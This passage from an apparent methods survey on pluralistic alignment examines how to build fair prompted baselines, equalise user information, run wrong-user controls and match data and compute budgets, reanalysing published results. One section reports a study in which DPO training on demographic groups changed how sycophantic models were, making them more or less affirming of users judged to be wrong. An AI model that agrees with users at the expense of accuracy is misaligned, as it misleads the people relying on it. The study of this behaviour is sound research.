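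Fine-tuning the community models may not have been necessary either. When the researchers replaced them with six health-related personas played by an ordinary Mistral-7B, the comments covered 44.2% of values. With ten personas, they covered 49.4%.

For LLaMA2-13B, the baseline's score seems to have changed more between the two papers than the method's. Modular Pluralism covered about 15% of values in both. The prompt covered 33% in VITAL, while the gain reported in the original paper implies that no baseline there covered more than about 12%. Perhaps health questions are easier to cover and the community models couldn't benefit from this, as the reply implies. Or the settings used for the original baselines may have lowered their scores. Testing these explanations would require rerunning the prompt and Modular Pluralism on the original questions.

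*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* came close to doing this. It proposed EthosAgents, in which one model generates six personas for each situation, another writes a comment from each persona, and the main model summarises the comments. The researchers re-ran Modular Pluralism on 3,133 of the original situations, but didn't run the prompt. With LLaMA2-13B, Modular Pluralism covered 22.2% of values and EthosAgents covered 30.0%. The Modular Pluralism score differed by 7 points from the original figure for the same model, which shows how much such scores can depend on the details of a run.

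The paper also omits the prompted baseline on VITAL, although it copies its other baseline scores from the VITAL paper, which two of its authors had worked on. Adding the missing row changes the result.

| Chat model | EthosAgents | One-sentence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 30.2 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 34.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 25.4 | 27.4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 22.3 | 33.0 |
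| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.7 | 29.4 |
| ChatGPT | 21.1 | 32.2 |

The prompt scores higher on four of the seven models. EthosAgents has a large lead on both Qwen models, but another table in the paper gives 25.5 for Qwen2.5-14B, which would put EthosAgents below the prompt on that model too. The paper's claim to have the best results so far on this test therefore depends on leaving out the strongest earlier baseline.

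### When personas help

The direct evidence on short demographic labels is mostly old and suggests small effects, as in the 2023 OpinionQA results described earlier. Labels can also lead a model to stereotype. Suppose 45% of car owners want more car-free streets. A model that always opposes them when given the label "car owner" matches the group's most common answer but leaves out the view of nearly half its members. A test that scores only the most common answer can't detect this, so a paper that uses personas should also compare the spread of answers within each group.

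More detailed personas can increase coverage when the details are relevant to the question. For EthosAgents with Qwen2.5-7B, personas with only a name and a core value gave 36.8% coverage, and adding a right or duty barely changed this. Adding an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, raised coverage to 42.7%, and the full set of six attributes gave 44.3%. Coverage also rose from 38.0% with one persona to 43.7% with three, but three more added less than a percentage point.

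Part of this gain may come from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which wrote the personas. The paper also describes a failure in which three or more of the six personas made similar arguments about health, while others had vague roles such as "Food Owner". Six personas may therefore give fewer than six perspectives, so a team should read a sample before relying on them.

Small changes in wording can matter more than the persona. In VITAL's steering test, adding an instruction lowered the base version of LLaMA2-13B's accuracy on value-laden situations from 18.9% to 1.8%. Guessing would score far higher than either, so many replies were probably in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. The instruction raised the chat version's accuracy from 19.8% to 27.6%. The published instruction asks for a response that reflects a "value, right, or duty", which fits these questions but not the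 ones about demographic groups. If the researchers used the same instruction for both, this mismatch may explain why accuracy on the demographic questions fell for six of the eight chat models when the instruction was added.

### When examples help

Examples can convey what a persona's name leaves out. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) compared persona prompts with and without examples on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The personas were 13 countries, three American political affiliations and four conversational styles. In one condition, the examples had correct labels, such as the answer most Nigerians gave to a survey question. In another, a base model guessed the labels without human help.

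The guessing procedure, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with random labels and changes them one at a time to find a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others. For example, if the model predicts that people who give a certain answer about religion will give a certain answer about family, the search will tend to keep those two answers together.

With Llama-3.1-70B, guessed labels did about as well as correct ones. On questions about countries, accuracy was 71.7% with guessed labels and 71.2% with correct ones. On questions about political affiliation, it was 81.9% and 81.0%. Both kinds of label did much better than the persona alone. The researchers then randomly altered the guessed labels, keeping the same number correct but making them less consistent with each other. Accuracy fell by about 8 points on both surveys, and on the country questions the advantage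 over the persona alone disappeared.

Badly chosen examples can therefore make in-context conditioning look useless as a baseline. For instance, pooling a few answers from residents who disagree may leave the model with no pattern to follow. The "correct" labels in this experiment were majority answers, which are probably more consistent than any one person's choices, so the gains may be smaller for individuals.

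The gains were also uneven. Examples helped for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. On the survey questions, they helped for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, a more mixed group.

When a model knows little about a group, asking a few well-chosen questions may work better than adding more guesses. For Nigeria, Mahbub and colleagues replaced four uncertain labels with real survey answers, and accuracy rose by 33 points to 70%. With four randomly chosen answers, accuracy was 42%. This is a promising way to build an inferred profile, but the evidence comes from one random seed and three countries, which the researchers picked because their initial scores were the lowest. Scores picked for being low tend to rise somewhat on a second attempt anyway.

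*Steerable Pluralism* found no such benefit from examples in a plain prompt. It gave models a target profile of attributes and asked them to choose the response that best matched it. Adding five similar scenarios with their correct answers changed accuracy by between −2.6 and +0.3 points. These models had only 3 or 7 billion parameters, and retrieval also failed with a 7B model in Dong and colleagues' study.

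### Trained and structured methods that beat a prompt

Other methods beat prompting in several recent comparisons. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* trained small models by reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The prompted baseline is the same model, instructed to reason step by step but given no further training.

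*Steerable Pluralism* uses few-shot comparative regression, which needs no training. The model reads five scored examples, then scores all the candidate responses on one attribute at a time. A formula then picks the response whose scores are closest to the target. Suppose the target is 1.0 for care and 0.2 for authority, and the model gives response A scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and response B scores of 0.7 and 0.1. A is 0.45 from the target and B is 0.32, so the formula picks B. The prompt it is compared against describes the target in words and lets the model choose the response.

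The table gives accuracy in percent. MIC is a set of moral questions and HelpSteer2 a set of rated chatbot responses.

| Test | Model | Prompt | New method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | Llama 3 8B | 62.4 | 81.1 | 18.7 |
| Value Kaleidoscope | Qwen2.5 7B | 65.5 | 81.3 | 15.8 |
| OpinionQA | Llama 3 8B | 53.5 | 72.3 | 18.8 |
| OpinionQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 55.7 | 70.2 | 14.5 |
| MIC | Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1 | 58.1 | 3.0 |
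| MIC | Llama 3.3 70B | 54.8 | 58.9 | 4.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0 | 59.0 | 7.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 68.4 | 11.2 |

The first four rows are strong evidence that training helps a small model when labelled answers are available, but reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the lead. On Value Kaleidoscope, supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data brought Llama 3 8B to 77.1%, which accounts for 14.7 of the 18.7 points, and reinforcement learning added the other 4. The paper acknowledges that its approach won't improve on Modular Pluralism without labelled data from the same domain.

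The researchers also prompted GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, which scored 76.5% on Value Kaleidoscope and 66.3% on OpinionQA. Against this baseline, the trained Llama model's lead shrinks to 4.6 and 6.0 points. The published results don't include GPT-4.1 with labelled examples in its prompt, which would have been the natural comparison.

Examples might have closed some of the remaining gap, because GPT-4.1's main problem on Value Kaleidoscope seems to have been knowing when to answer "neither". Its accuracy was 80.7% on questions where the correct answer was "supports" or "opposes". Its F1 score, which also reflects how often it was right when it took a side, was 87.6%. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that when it took a side, it picked the right one about 95% of the time, about as often as the trained Qwen model. The trained models could learn when the dataset uses "neither"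 from many labelled cases, but GPT-4.1 was given none.

On MIC and HelpSteer2, the plain prompt did worse when the target contained many attributes. It was also poor at choosing low-scoring responses when the target called for them, probably because chat training teaches models to prefer helpful and moral answers. Scoring each attribute separately avoids much of this. The procedure uses only prompts and a formula, so other teams could use it as a baseline for their trained methods.

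Running the prompt several times can matter as much as the choice of method. On MIC, the 3B model with the plain prompt scored 50.1% when it answered once and 55.1% when the researchers took the majority of five answers. That 5-point gain is larger than the new method's 3-point lead. A fair test should therefore give both methods the same number of attempts. *Steerable Pluralism* gave each method five in the comparison above.

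### Why results from small models may not carry over

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and nearly all of VITAL's models date from 2023 or 2024. Prompting depends on a model's ability to follow instructions, which has improved a lot since then. VITAL's steering results show the effect. On value-laden situations, prompting was 14 to 26 points more accurate than Modular Pluralism with the chat versions of LLaMA3-8B, ChatGPT and both Qwen2.5 models, but 1 to 8 points less accurate with Gemma-7B and the three LLaMA2 models. One of those LLaMA2 models has 70 billion parameters, so a model's age and training can matter more than its size.

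But stronger models don't always favour the plain prompt. On HelpSteer2, comparative regression's lead grew from 7 points with a 3-billion-parameter model to 11 with a 70-billion-parameter model. Examples can also become more useful with scale. In Mahbub and colleagues' experiments, guessed examples made OLMo-3-7B worse than the persona alone on three of four datasets, and only the largest model fully matched correct labels on the country questions. On the conversation styles, however, the smaller model in each family gained more.

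Whichever method wins on a 7B model, the result is weak evidence about how the methods would compare on a current model. Teams often train small models because they can't afford to train large ones, which is fine if their claims are about small models. But a user can try the same prompt on a newer model within minutes, while a trained method may need another training run. A paper that recommends its method for general use should at least report how well the best prompt does on a current model, even if the trained method can't be run on that model.

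### Minimum requirements for a prompted baseline

A prompted baseline should meet these conditions before anyone draws a conclusion from beating it:

- The prompt describes the actual task. It asks for all the main positions if the claim is about Overton pluralism, for percentages if it is about distributions, and for a particular perspective if it is about steering.
- It runs on the same model as the new method, and also on a strong current model.
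- The results include the model with no instruction.
- If the new method learned from labelled judgments, at least one prompt contains examples of them.
- The team tries several wordings, chooses between them on validation data and reports how much the scores vary. How much effort this should take is a question for the section on tuning.
- Both methods get the same number of attempts and the same limit on answer length.
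- The paper prints the complete prompts and says how many replies the scoring program couldn't read.

The clearest sign of a weak baseline in a results table is a prompt that scores lower than no instruction, or no better than guessing. Another warning sign is a paper whose only prompt is a single sentence while its own method makes a dozen calls to several models. If a paper has no prompted baseline at all, readers can check earlier papers on the same benchmark, since one of them may have published one.

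## Giving every method the same information about users

Even a well-written prompt makes a weak baseline if the new method is given far more information about the users. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapted four small language models to 13 American demographic groups, such as Republicans and people who have never married. The prompted models received a single label, such as "Education level: HS or less", while the trained models learned from 13,500 to 28,170 preference pairs per group. In each pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer in a Pew survey.

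The researchers then tested the models on new survey questions. The table shows how often a model favoured its own group's most common answer and how often it favoured another group's, on questions where those answers differ.

| | Own group's answer | Another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| Prompt with a label | 0.302 | 0.282 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.377 | 0.303 |
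| DPO | 0.406 | 0.280 |

DPO beat the prompt by 10.4 points, but the prompt contained almost no information about the group, so the gap doesn't show that training works better than prompting. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that it does. They treat the prompt's result as a floor, the performance achievable with a label alone. The wording may have lowered the prompt's score further, since it described the person the model was talking to and didn't include an instruction to answer as a member of the group.

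The prompt could have included much more information about each political group. Each group's 28,170 pairs consist of 30 pairs for each of 939 survey questions, and a language model wrote all the replies. So all we can learn about Republicans from the pairs is their most common answer to each question. At 50 words per question and answer, that is about 47,000 words, which would fit in one prompt for many current models. For a smaller model, a retrieval step could select the ten most relevant answers. Either baseline would have shown how much of the 10.4 points came from the training and how much from the survey answers.

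Supervised fine-tuning and DPO used the same pairs, so comparing them is a fairer test of the algorithms, although supervised fine-tuning learned only from the preferred replies. DPO led by 2.9 points. Matches with other groups, in the right-hand column, fell slightly, whereas they would have risen if DPO had only taught the models to favour popular answers.

The study mainly examined a side effect of this training, sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. The researchers measured seven aspects of it with test questions that carried no demographic labels. The effects depended on which group's answers were used for training. DPO on Republicans' answers made all four models less affirming towards people who described conflicts in which other readers had judged them to be in the wrong, while DPO on Democrats' answers made three of the four more affirming. With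 equal amounts of data, the match with women's answers also improved by 6.3 points more than the match with men's. These figures are rough because each model went through training only once and none had more than 8 billion parameters.

### What a method can know

Information parity means that every method has access to the same information about the user or group. A method may receive no information about them, or it may receive a group label, a written profile or a record of past choices. It may also have other users' data, from which it can learn which tastes tend to go together. A paper should list this information separately for training and testing, because a method that receives none at test time may still have a lot of information about users stored in its parameters.

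| Method | What it learns from in training | What it receives about the user at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Nothing | Nothing |
| One-line persona | Nothing | A group label |
| Prompt with examples | Nothing | The user's past choices |
| Pooled reward model | Everyone's choices, without names | Nothing |
| Variational Preference Learning | Other users' choices, sorted by user | The user's past choices |
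| Separate reward model per user | The user's own choices | Only which model belongs to the user |
| DPO in the sycophancy study | The group's answers to 450–939 questions | Only which model belongs to the group |

"Nothing" here means nothing from the study's own data. Every language model has already read a great deal about Republicans before anyone prompts it.

The prompt with examples and Variational Preference Learning look like they have the same information at test time, but only the latter has trained on other people's choices. It might have learned that people who want short answers usually dislike jokes, or just what the test questions look like. A baseline with the same information would be a model fine-tuned on those other users' choices, with the new user's past choices in its prompt. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a pooled model, as well as several baselines that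 receive each user's past choices.

Some kinds of information about users predict their ratings much better than others. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) compares demographics, past examples and written profiles of a person's values as predictors of that person's ratings. Demographics usually added little, except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation was highly predictive. On the four large datasets, the written profiles kept over 70% of the usable information in the examples. A method that learns from past choices should therefore beat one that uses only demographics on most datasets, even if its algorithm is no better.

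The user information must not contain the test answers. *Aplaud* (2026) builds each user's profile from demographic data and ten of their survey answers, and it removes those ten questions before dividing the rest into training and test sets. When it retrains and retests every method without profiles, all of them become less accurate, so the profiles helped the baselines as well as the new method.

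### How far a method can get without knowing the user

A baseline with no user information can score well even on a test of personalization. In *Personalized RewardBench*, a reward model has to pick the response that meets a particular user's criteria. Guessing would be right half the time, but strong reward models reach about 70% to 75% without any information about the user. If a new method scores 74% with a user profile, that is very little evidence that the profile helped.

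The paper attributes this to the overlap between personal criteria and ordinary good advice. In one example, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to their supervisor, which most people would appreciate. A model given the user's actual criteria scored 98% to 99%, so methods that can work out what a user wants could still raise scores considerably.

Two other results suggest that general quality and style also help identify the right response. The paper says that both responses in a pair are of similarly high quality, but human raters scored the rejected ones 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Simple classifiers using only style features, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, picked the right response 61% to 65% of the time. The paper treats this as evidence against stylistic shortcuts because accuracy never exceeds 65%, but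 it is well above the 50% expected from guessing.

More information doesn't always help. When the researchers added raw histories to the prompts of general reward models, accuracy fell, probably because these models had never trained on such input. Information parity only requires that a baseline be able to use the same information. The team should therefore try the baseline with and without the profile, and choose between them using validation data.

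The paper also shows why a table of inputs is worth including. It reports results "without profile" and "with profile" for models fine-tuned on preference data. According to its implementation details, however, two of the five methods received profile-style context in both conditions, and the "with profile" version added a summary of the user's history. For those two methods, the comparison measures what the summary adds to a profile, although readers who looked only at the column headings would think it measured the value of having a profile at all.

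### The wrong-user control, step by step

A wrong-user control replaces one user's history with another person's. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of the resulting fall in accuracy can have causes unrelated to what the method has learned about individuals. Researchers often conclude from such a fall that the method has learned something about them.

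Their main task was to sort news articles into 15 categories for 323 users. A trained add-on compressed six articles from each user's history into a short list of vectors and fed these to a 3-billion-parameter model, which stayed unchanged. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs. The last column, calculated from unrounded values, shows how many points higher accuracy was with the user's own history.

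| Training | History at test time | Accuracy | Advantage of own history |
|---|---|---|---|
| With own history | Own | 79.4% | |
| With own history | None | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| Without history | None | 77.1% | 2.3 |
| With own history | A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| With own history | A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| With own history | Synthetic, on the same topics | 78.4% | 0.9 |

The simplest test removes the history from the trained model's input. Performance drops by 4.8 points, but this exaggerates the history's contribution because the model learned to rely on it during training. A fairer baseline is a second model trained without histories, which learned to get more out of the article itself. The model with histories outperforms this baseline by 2.3 points.

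The usual wrong-user control then replaces the user's history with a random user's. This lowers accuracy by 10.1 points, more than four times the benefit of having the user's own history. The model now scores 7.9 points below the no-history baseline, so most of the drop is damage from a misleading history. A paper that reported only this swap would make personalization look far more valuable than it is.

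A random user also tends to write or read about different subjects. Romanova and colleagues therefore paired each user with someone whose articles were similar, and the drop shrank to 3.6 points. They then built synthetic histories from several other users' articles, matching the categories and as much of the wording as they could. With these histories, the drop was 0.9 points, and the more conservative of their two 95% intervals runs from −0.3 to 2.1.

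The category names alone explain much of the original drop. When the history contained six category names and no article text, the model scored 8.7 points higher with the user's own names than with a random user's, which is 86% of the full difference. The model seems to benefit mainly from information about which subjects come up often for this user.

It's debatable whether using a person's usual topics should count as personalization. Knowing that someone mostly deals with politics is knowing something about them, and the user benefits if it makes the system more accurate. But if topics explain the improvement, a short list of them would do nearly as well as the full history, require less computation, and reveal less about the user. The matched swaps matter most when a paper claims to have captured something more particular, such as a person's values or style.

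### Users the model has never met

All 323 users had also appeared in the training data, as often happens when researchers split a dataset by date. The model could have learned facts about particular users and used the history only to recognize them. To check this, the researchers trained new models on half the users and tested the models on both halves. The table shows the advantage of a user's own history in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

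| Own history compared with | Users from training | New users |
|---|---|---|
| No history at test time | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| A random user's | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| A similar user's | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Synthetic, on the same topics | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

For new users, the advantage over a similar user's history is 0.65 points, and the interval includes zero. The random swap still lowers the score by 7.9 points, so a team that ran only the random swap would have concluded that personalization works well for new users.

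Another experiment supports the idea that models can use histories to identify users. The researchers trained models after replacing each user's history with that of a similar user, always the same one. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost the same as with the right histories, and it fell to 76.1% when they restored users' own histories. This doesn't prove that the model memorized users, because it could also have learned from the topics in the similar user's history.

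Which column matters depends on the claim. A company that will serve the people whose data it trained on can reasonably report results for users from training, but showing that a method can adapt to anyone requires results for new users.

The study's detailed results come from one news task, which the benchmark has since replaced, with histories of only six articles and models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The intervals for new users don't rule out a small benefit. The researchers didn't train a no-history model for the test with new users, so the 0.8-point gain there may be an overestimate, as the 4.8-point gain was. On four other tasks, a random user's history did about as well as the user's own. Sorting news articles has little to do with conflicting values, so these effects may differ in size for pluralistic alignment, although the same controls would work there.

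### When a swap changes little or nothing

A wrong history doesn't always do harm. *APeB* (2026) ran a swap test on 500 shopping sessions, in which three models had to pick which of two similar products a user bought. The user's real history raised accuracy substantially, while another user's history of the same length left it about where it was with no history, so the swap penalty is a fair measure of what the history adds in this test. But the researchers matched the replacement only on length, so the gain may come from the kinds of product people buy as well as from their particular tastes.

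Sometimes a swap has almost no effect because the method used the information at an earlier stage. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a language model wrote 64 candidate texts for each user, with the user's profile in the prompt. A small ranking model then picked one, and the researchers scored the chosen text by its word overlap with a text written for or by that user. They compared this ranking model with six personalized reward models choosing from the same candidates.

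When Ma and colleagues gave each user another person's fitted parameters or past examples, the score changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method. The gaps between methods were often larger. On the Amazon data, the best reward model scored 0.2690 and the new ranking model 0.2641. The methods therefore differed mainly in how well they identified good candidates in general, even though most of them have components for personalization. Ma and colleagues explain that all the candidates already reflected the user's profile, which left little to personalize. To test whether the profile helps at all, a team would have to swap it before the model writes the candidates.

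Their comparison also gave the methods unequal information. The reward models received labelled comparisons from up to eight of each user's earlier interactions, while the new ranking model received a written profile and no such labels. But the ranking model was trained on the same word-overlap scores that produced the reward models' labels, so the information differed less than "zero preference labels" suggests, and a near-tie is less impressive than it might seem.

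Choosing the replacement user information takes some care. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tests how demographic details affect simulated survey answers. It shuffles whole profiles among respondents and keeps each replacement the same for every question and model. Because the shuffle was unrestricted, two people kept their own profiles, which hardly matters in a large survey but could in a small one. *Less Is Personal* (2026) replaces a user's records with other people's records on similar content, and checks whether the matching procedure could create a false effect. It warns that even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of who the user is.

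### Two questions that one comparison can't answer

When a new method has both a new algorithm and more information about users than the baseline, its lead can reflect both how well the algorithm uses information and how much the extra information helps. Suppose a team predicts which replies residents prefer on the car-free streets plan and gets the following results, which are invented for illustration.

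| | Group label | 20 past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 60% | 68% |
| New method | 63% | 72% |

A paper that compared its method using past choices with a prompt using a label would report a gain of 12 points. The other two results make it possible to split that gain:

72 − 60 = (72 − 68) + (68 − 60) = 4 + 8.

Replacing the label with past choices in the prompt adds 8 points, and switching from the prompt to the new algorithm then adds 4. Switching the algorithm first adds 3 points, and replacing the label with past choices then adds 9. The splits differ because the new algorithm is slightly better at using past choices, so neither split is the only correct one. A paper can report all four results.

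Someone choosing between algorithms needs the 4-point figure, while a city deciding whether to collect residents' past choices needs the figure of 8 or 9 points. The city might also find that a prompt gets most of the benefit without any training.

### When unequal information is fair

Sometimes a baseline can't have the same information. A city might let a company train on anonymous survey answers but forbid it to store individual residents' choices. A baseline that puts a resident's past choices in the prompt would then break the rules, and a method that works without those choices shouldn't have to outperform it. The same restriction has to apply to the proposed method. Parameters fitted to one resident's choices are also data about that resident, so researchers can't exclude the prompt on privacy grounds and then train a separate model for each person.

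Context length can also limit how much user data a prompted baseline receives. Some per-user models in Dong and colleagues' comparison were trained on up to 100,000 samples, too many to fit in a prompt. In such cases, the baseline should get as much of the data as fits, through retrieval or an inferred profile.

Many limits of this kind are only conventions. In the news-headline data that Ma and colleagues used, the median user has 143 past articles with headlines, but the prompt includes three because the benchmark's protocol sets that number. Current models could read many more. A paper that cites context length as the reason for a limit should state how many tokens are available and show that the user's history exceeds that number.

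Even when the limit is real, a better-informed baseline is a useful reference. If it scores 72% and the restricted method scores 70%, the city learns that protecting residents' past choices lowers the score by about 2 points.

### A set of comparisons that answers both questions

A team can separate the effect of its algorithm from the effect of the user information by testing one main version of its method, with all the user information it was designed to use, alongside a few comparisons.

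| Compare the full method with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| The best prompt, with the same information | Whether the algorithm uses the information better |
| The same method, trained and tested without user information | What the information adds |
| The same method, trained and tested with only a group label | What detailed data add to a label |
| The full method, with a similar user's information | Whether this user's own details matter |
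| The full method, with a random user's information | How much a wrong history hurts |

The team should also run the prompt without user information and with the label alone, to show how much the same facts help without training. If the new method learned from other users' choices, the team should add a pooled model fine-tuned on those choices, with the user's information in its prompt. If the new method can't run without user information, as when it trains a separate model for each person, it needs a pooled model as its no-history baseline.

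The version without user information and the version with only a label each need a new training run, while the swaps reuse the full model and take almost no extra compute. A team with enough compute for only one extra run should train the no-history baseline, because neither a swap nor a hidden history can replace it. All comparisons should include users left out of training, and the margins of error should come from resampling users, since one person's answers are not independent of each other.

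If the new method beats the prompt only when the prompt includes less information about users, the result shows that the information is valuable. The paper can still recommend collecting it, but should say that adding it to a prompt works just as well.

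## Matching data and compute budgets

Two methods can receive the same facts about the city's residents and still use very different amounts of data and compute. One may learn from ten times as many judgments, or generate eight drafts for every answer it returns. Either difference can raise scores regardless of the method, so a team has to count both judgments and drafts before it credits a gain to a new algorithm.

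The team can measure the data budget by the number of preference pairs, the number of people who supplied them and the cost of collecting them. It can measure the compute budget by the size of the base model, the compute used in training, and the number of model calls and tokens (words or parts of words) each answer takes.

### Why a comparison can't equalize everything

Equalizing one of these quantities usually makes another unequal. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports a cost of about $0.0023 for a worked example from GPT-4o for supervised fine-tuning, and $0.0011 for a preference judgment for DPO. At those prices, $23 buys 10,000 worked examples or about 21,000 judgments, so a team can give the two methods the same number of examples or the same money, but not both.

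Training compute can differ even when the examples are identical. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the standard estimate of about 6 operations per parameter for each token a model trains on and 2 for each token it only processes. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies uses one reply per pair. DPO trains on both replies and also runs both through a frozen copy of the original model. If the replies are equally long, DPO uses 2 × (6 + 2) = 16 operations per parameter for every 6 that supervised fine-tuning uses, or about 2.7 times the compute.

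Datasets with similar numbers of pairs can also come from very different numbers of people. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, trained reward models on about 21,000 preferences from 10 users of a version of TL;DR, and on about 27,000 from 1,232 users of PRISM. They then tested the models on new users. On TL;DR, the best personalized model predicted 87.0% of choices and the pooled model 73.7%. On PRISM, the best personalized model predicted 62.7% and the pooled model 64.5%. The TL;DR preferences were also much simpler, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairs per person, but 2,100 preferences from each user surely help more than 22.

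Since something has to differ, the claim should decide what stays equal.

| Claim | Hold equal | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| The method learns more from the same judgments | Pairs, users and pairs per user | Training compute |
| It gets more from the same collection budget | Money spent on annotation | How many examples of each kind |
| It makes better use of training hardware | Base model and training compute | Data used |
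| It gives better answers at the same running cost | Tokens or money per answer | One-time training cost |
| It is the cheapest way to run a service | Quality of the answers | Expected number of queries |

### What happens to gains when the data match

Rezk and colleagues' other test shows why a pooled model needs the same training data as a personalized one. The task was to write a research paper's title from its abstract, as its author would. The reward models learned from about 23,700 preferences of 485 other researchers, then influenced each word a language model wrote. The prompted baseline skipped this training and put eight of the user's own past preferences, chosen for similarity, in the prompt. Scores measure word overlap with the author's real title, from 0 to 100.

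| Language model | No adaptation | Pooled reward model | Best personalized reward model | Examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.32 | 41.37 | 41.40 | 39.95 |
| 1.5B | 43.83 | 45.47 | 45.47 | 43.96 |
| 3B | 44.86 | 45.14 | 45.16 | 46.82 |
| 7B | 45.46 | 45.96 | 45.97 | 48.90 |

With the 7B model, the best personalized method scores half a point higher than no adaptation, which a paper could report as a small success. It scores only 0.01 points higher than the pooled model, which uses the same data. Putting examples in the prompt scores lower than the reward models at the two smaller sizes and higher at the two larger ones, by 2.9 points at 7B, even though this baseline never used the other researchers' preferences.

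This comparison doesn't match compute. The prompt makes the input longer, while the decoding method that applies the reward models is one of several that need at least two models running at once, according to *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025). A task involving titles is also very different from one involving conflicting values. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) contrasts these results with other papers that report gains from personalization, and treats the disagreement as unresolved by experiments so far.

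A claim about learning from little data needs scores at several dataset sizes, because the best method can change as the dataset grows. Raghavendra and colleagues carried out more than 1,000 training runs with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. Below 1,000 examples, using only supervised data worked best. With larger budgets, mixtures with more preference data did better. On three of their four tasks, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter of them supervised worked about as well as training on 20,000 with three quarters supervised. A baseline with a badly chosen mixture could therefore need four times as much data to perform as well.

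*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) compares personalization methods that all learned from the same 50 or 64 choices per simulated user. The paper's new method scores each response on 20 features, such as humour, and learns how much weight each user gives them. The researchers also compared their reward model with an ordinary one at 8, 16 and 32 choices, and theirs did better at every size. In this study the prompted baselines lost. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the best prompt raised an LLM judge's personalization score by 0.33 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.43 for DPO and 0.51 for the new method.

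### Hidden extras and the controls for them

Some resources don't appear in the number of preference pairs or the reported training time. Each of them needs a control arm, an extra version of the baseline that gets the same resource.

| Hidden extra | Control arm |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data from a stronger model | The baseline, trained on the same synthetic data |
| Supervised training before the main method | The model after supervised training only, and the baseline started from that model |
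| Several helper models for each answer | One model with the same number of calls and tokens |
| Best-of-N sampling | The baseline with the same N and the same way of choosing |

Thonet and colleagues report that learning the feature weights for eight users took about 7 seconds on a CPU, while training the usual reward model took about 50 minutes on a GPU. The 7 seconds don't include the work that makes the weights easy to learn. GPT-4o read the whole questionnaire and proposed the features, and a smaller model then scored every response on each feature. Scoring four responses to each of 50 questions takes 4,000 passes, though all users share the resulting scores.

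The paper includes a useful control for this, an earlier method that uses the same features. On the role-playing dataset, the ordinary reward model predicted 63.9% of choices, the earlier method with GPT-4o's features 66.5%, and the new method 69.4%. The new method's lead over the ordinary reward model is 5.5 points, and its lead over the earlier method with the same features is about half that, 2.9 points. GPT-4o also chose the simulated users' preferred responses, which may make its features more useful here than they would be with real people.

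Supervised training can account for most of a gain that a paper credits to a later stage, as it did in the reinforcement learning results on Value Kaleidoscope described earlier. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that supervised training alone often improves preference scores, and that DPO without supervised training often does no better. Omitting supervised training can also severely weaken a DPO baseline. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, moving less than 10% of the budget to supervised examples improved results on analytical tasks such as school mathematics by 15% to 20%.

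Helper models are harder to match. Modular Pluralism uses six of them for a single Overton answer, so its natural control is one model that writes six comments itself and then summarises them. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a single model to do well. If helpers only pass on messages derived from text the main model could read itself, those messages can't contain more information about the right answer than the text. A model that made perfect use of the text would therefore do at least as well alone. This argument covers personas played by the main model but not helpers fine-tuned on a community's writing, which add outside information, so there is good reason to test the two kinds separately.

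Debate between models needs the same control. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) reports that two models debating a question about social norms are more accurate than one model answering once, and that accuracy is more even across cultures. But a debate produces far more text. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) measured how much this matters on mathematics problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, debate raised accuracy on school problems from 72.0% to 74.0%, but asking the same model repeatedly and taking the most common answer gave 79.2% for the same number of tokens. This 5-point advantage over debate was not significant after a correction for testing several methods.

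Across 36 such comparisons, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, no method was significantly better than repeated sampling with the same compute budget, and ten were significantly worse. All ten involved a model criticising, rewriting or choosing among its own answers. These are small models and problems with one right answer, so the figures may not carry over to pluralistic alignment, but repeated sampling with an equal compute budget is still an applicable control.

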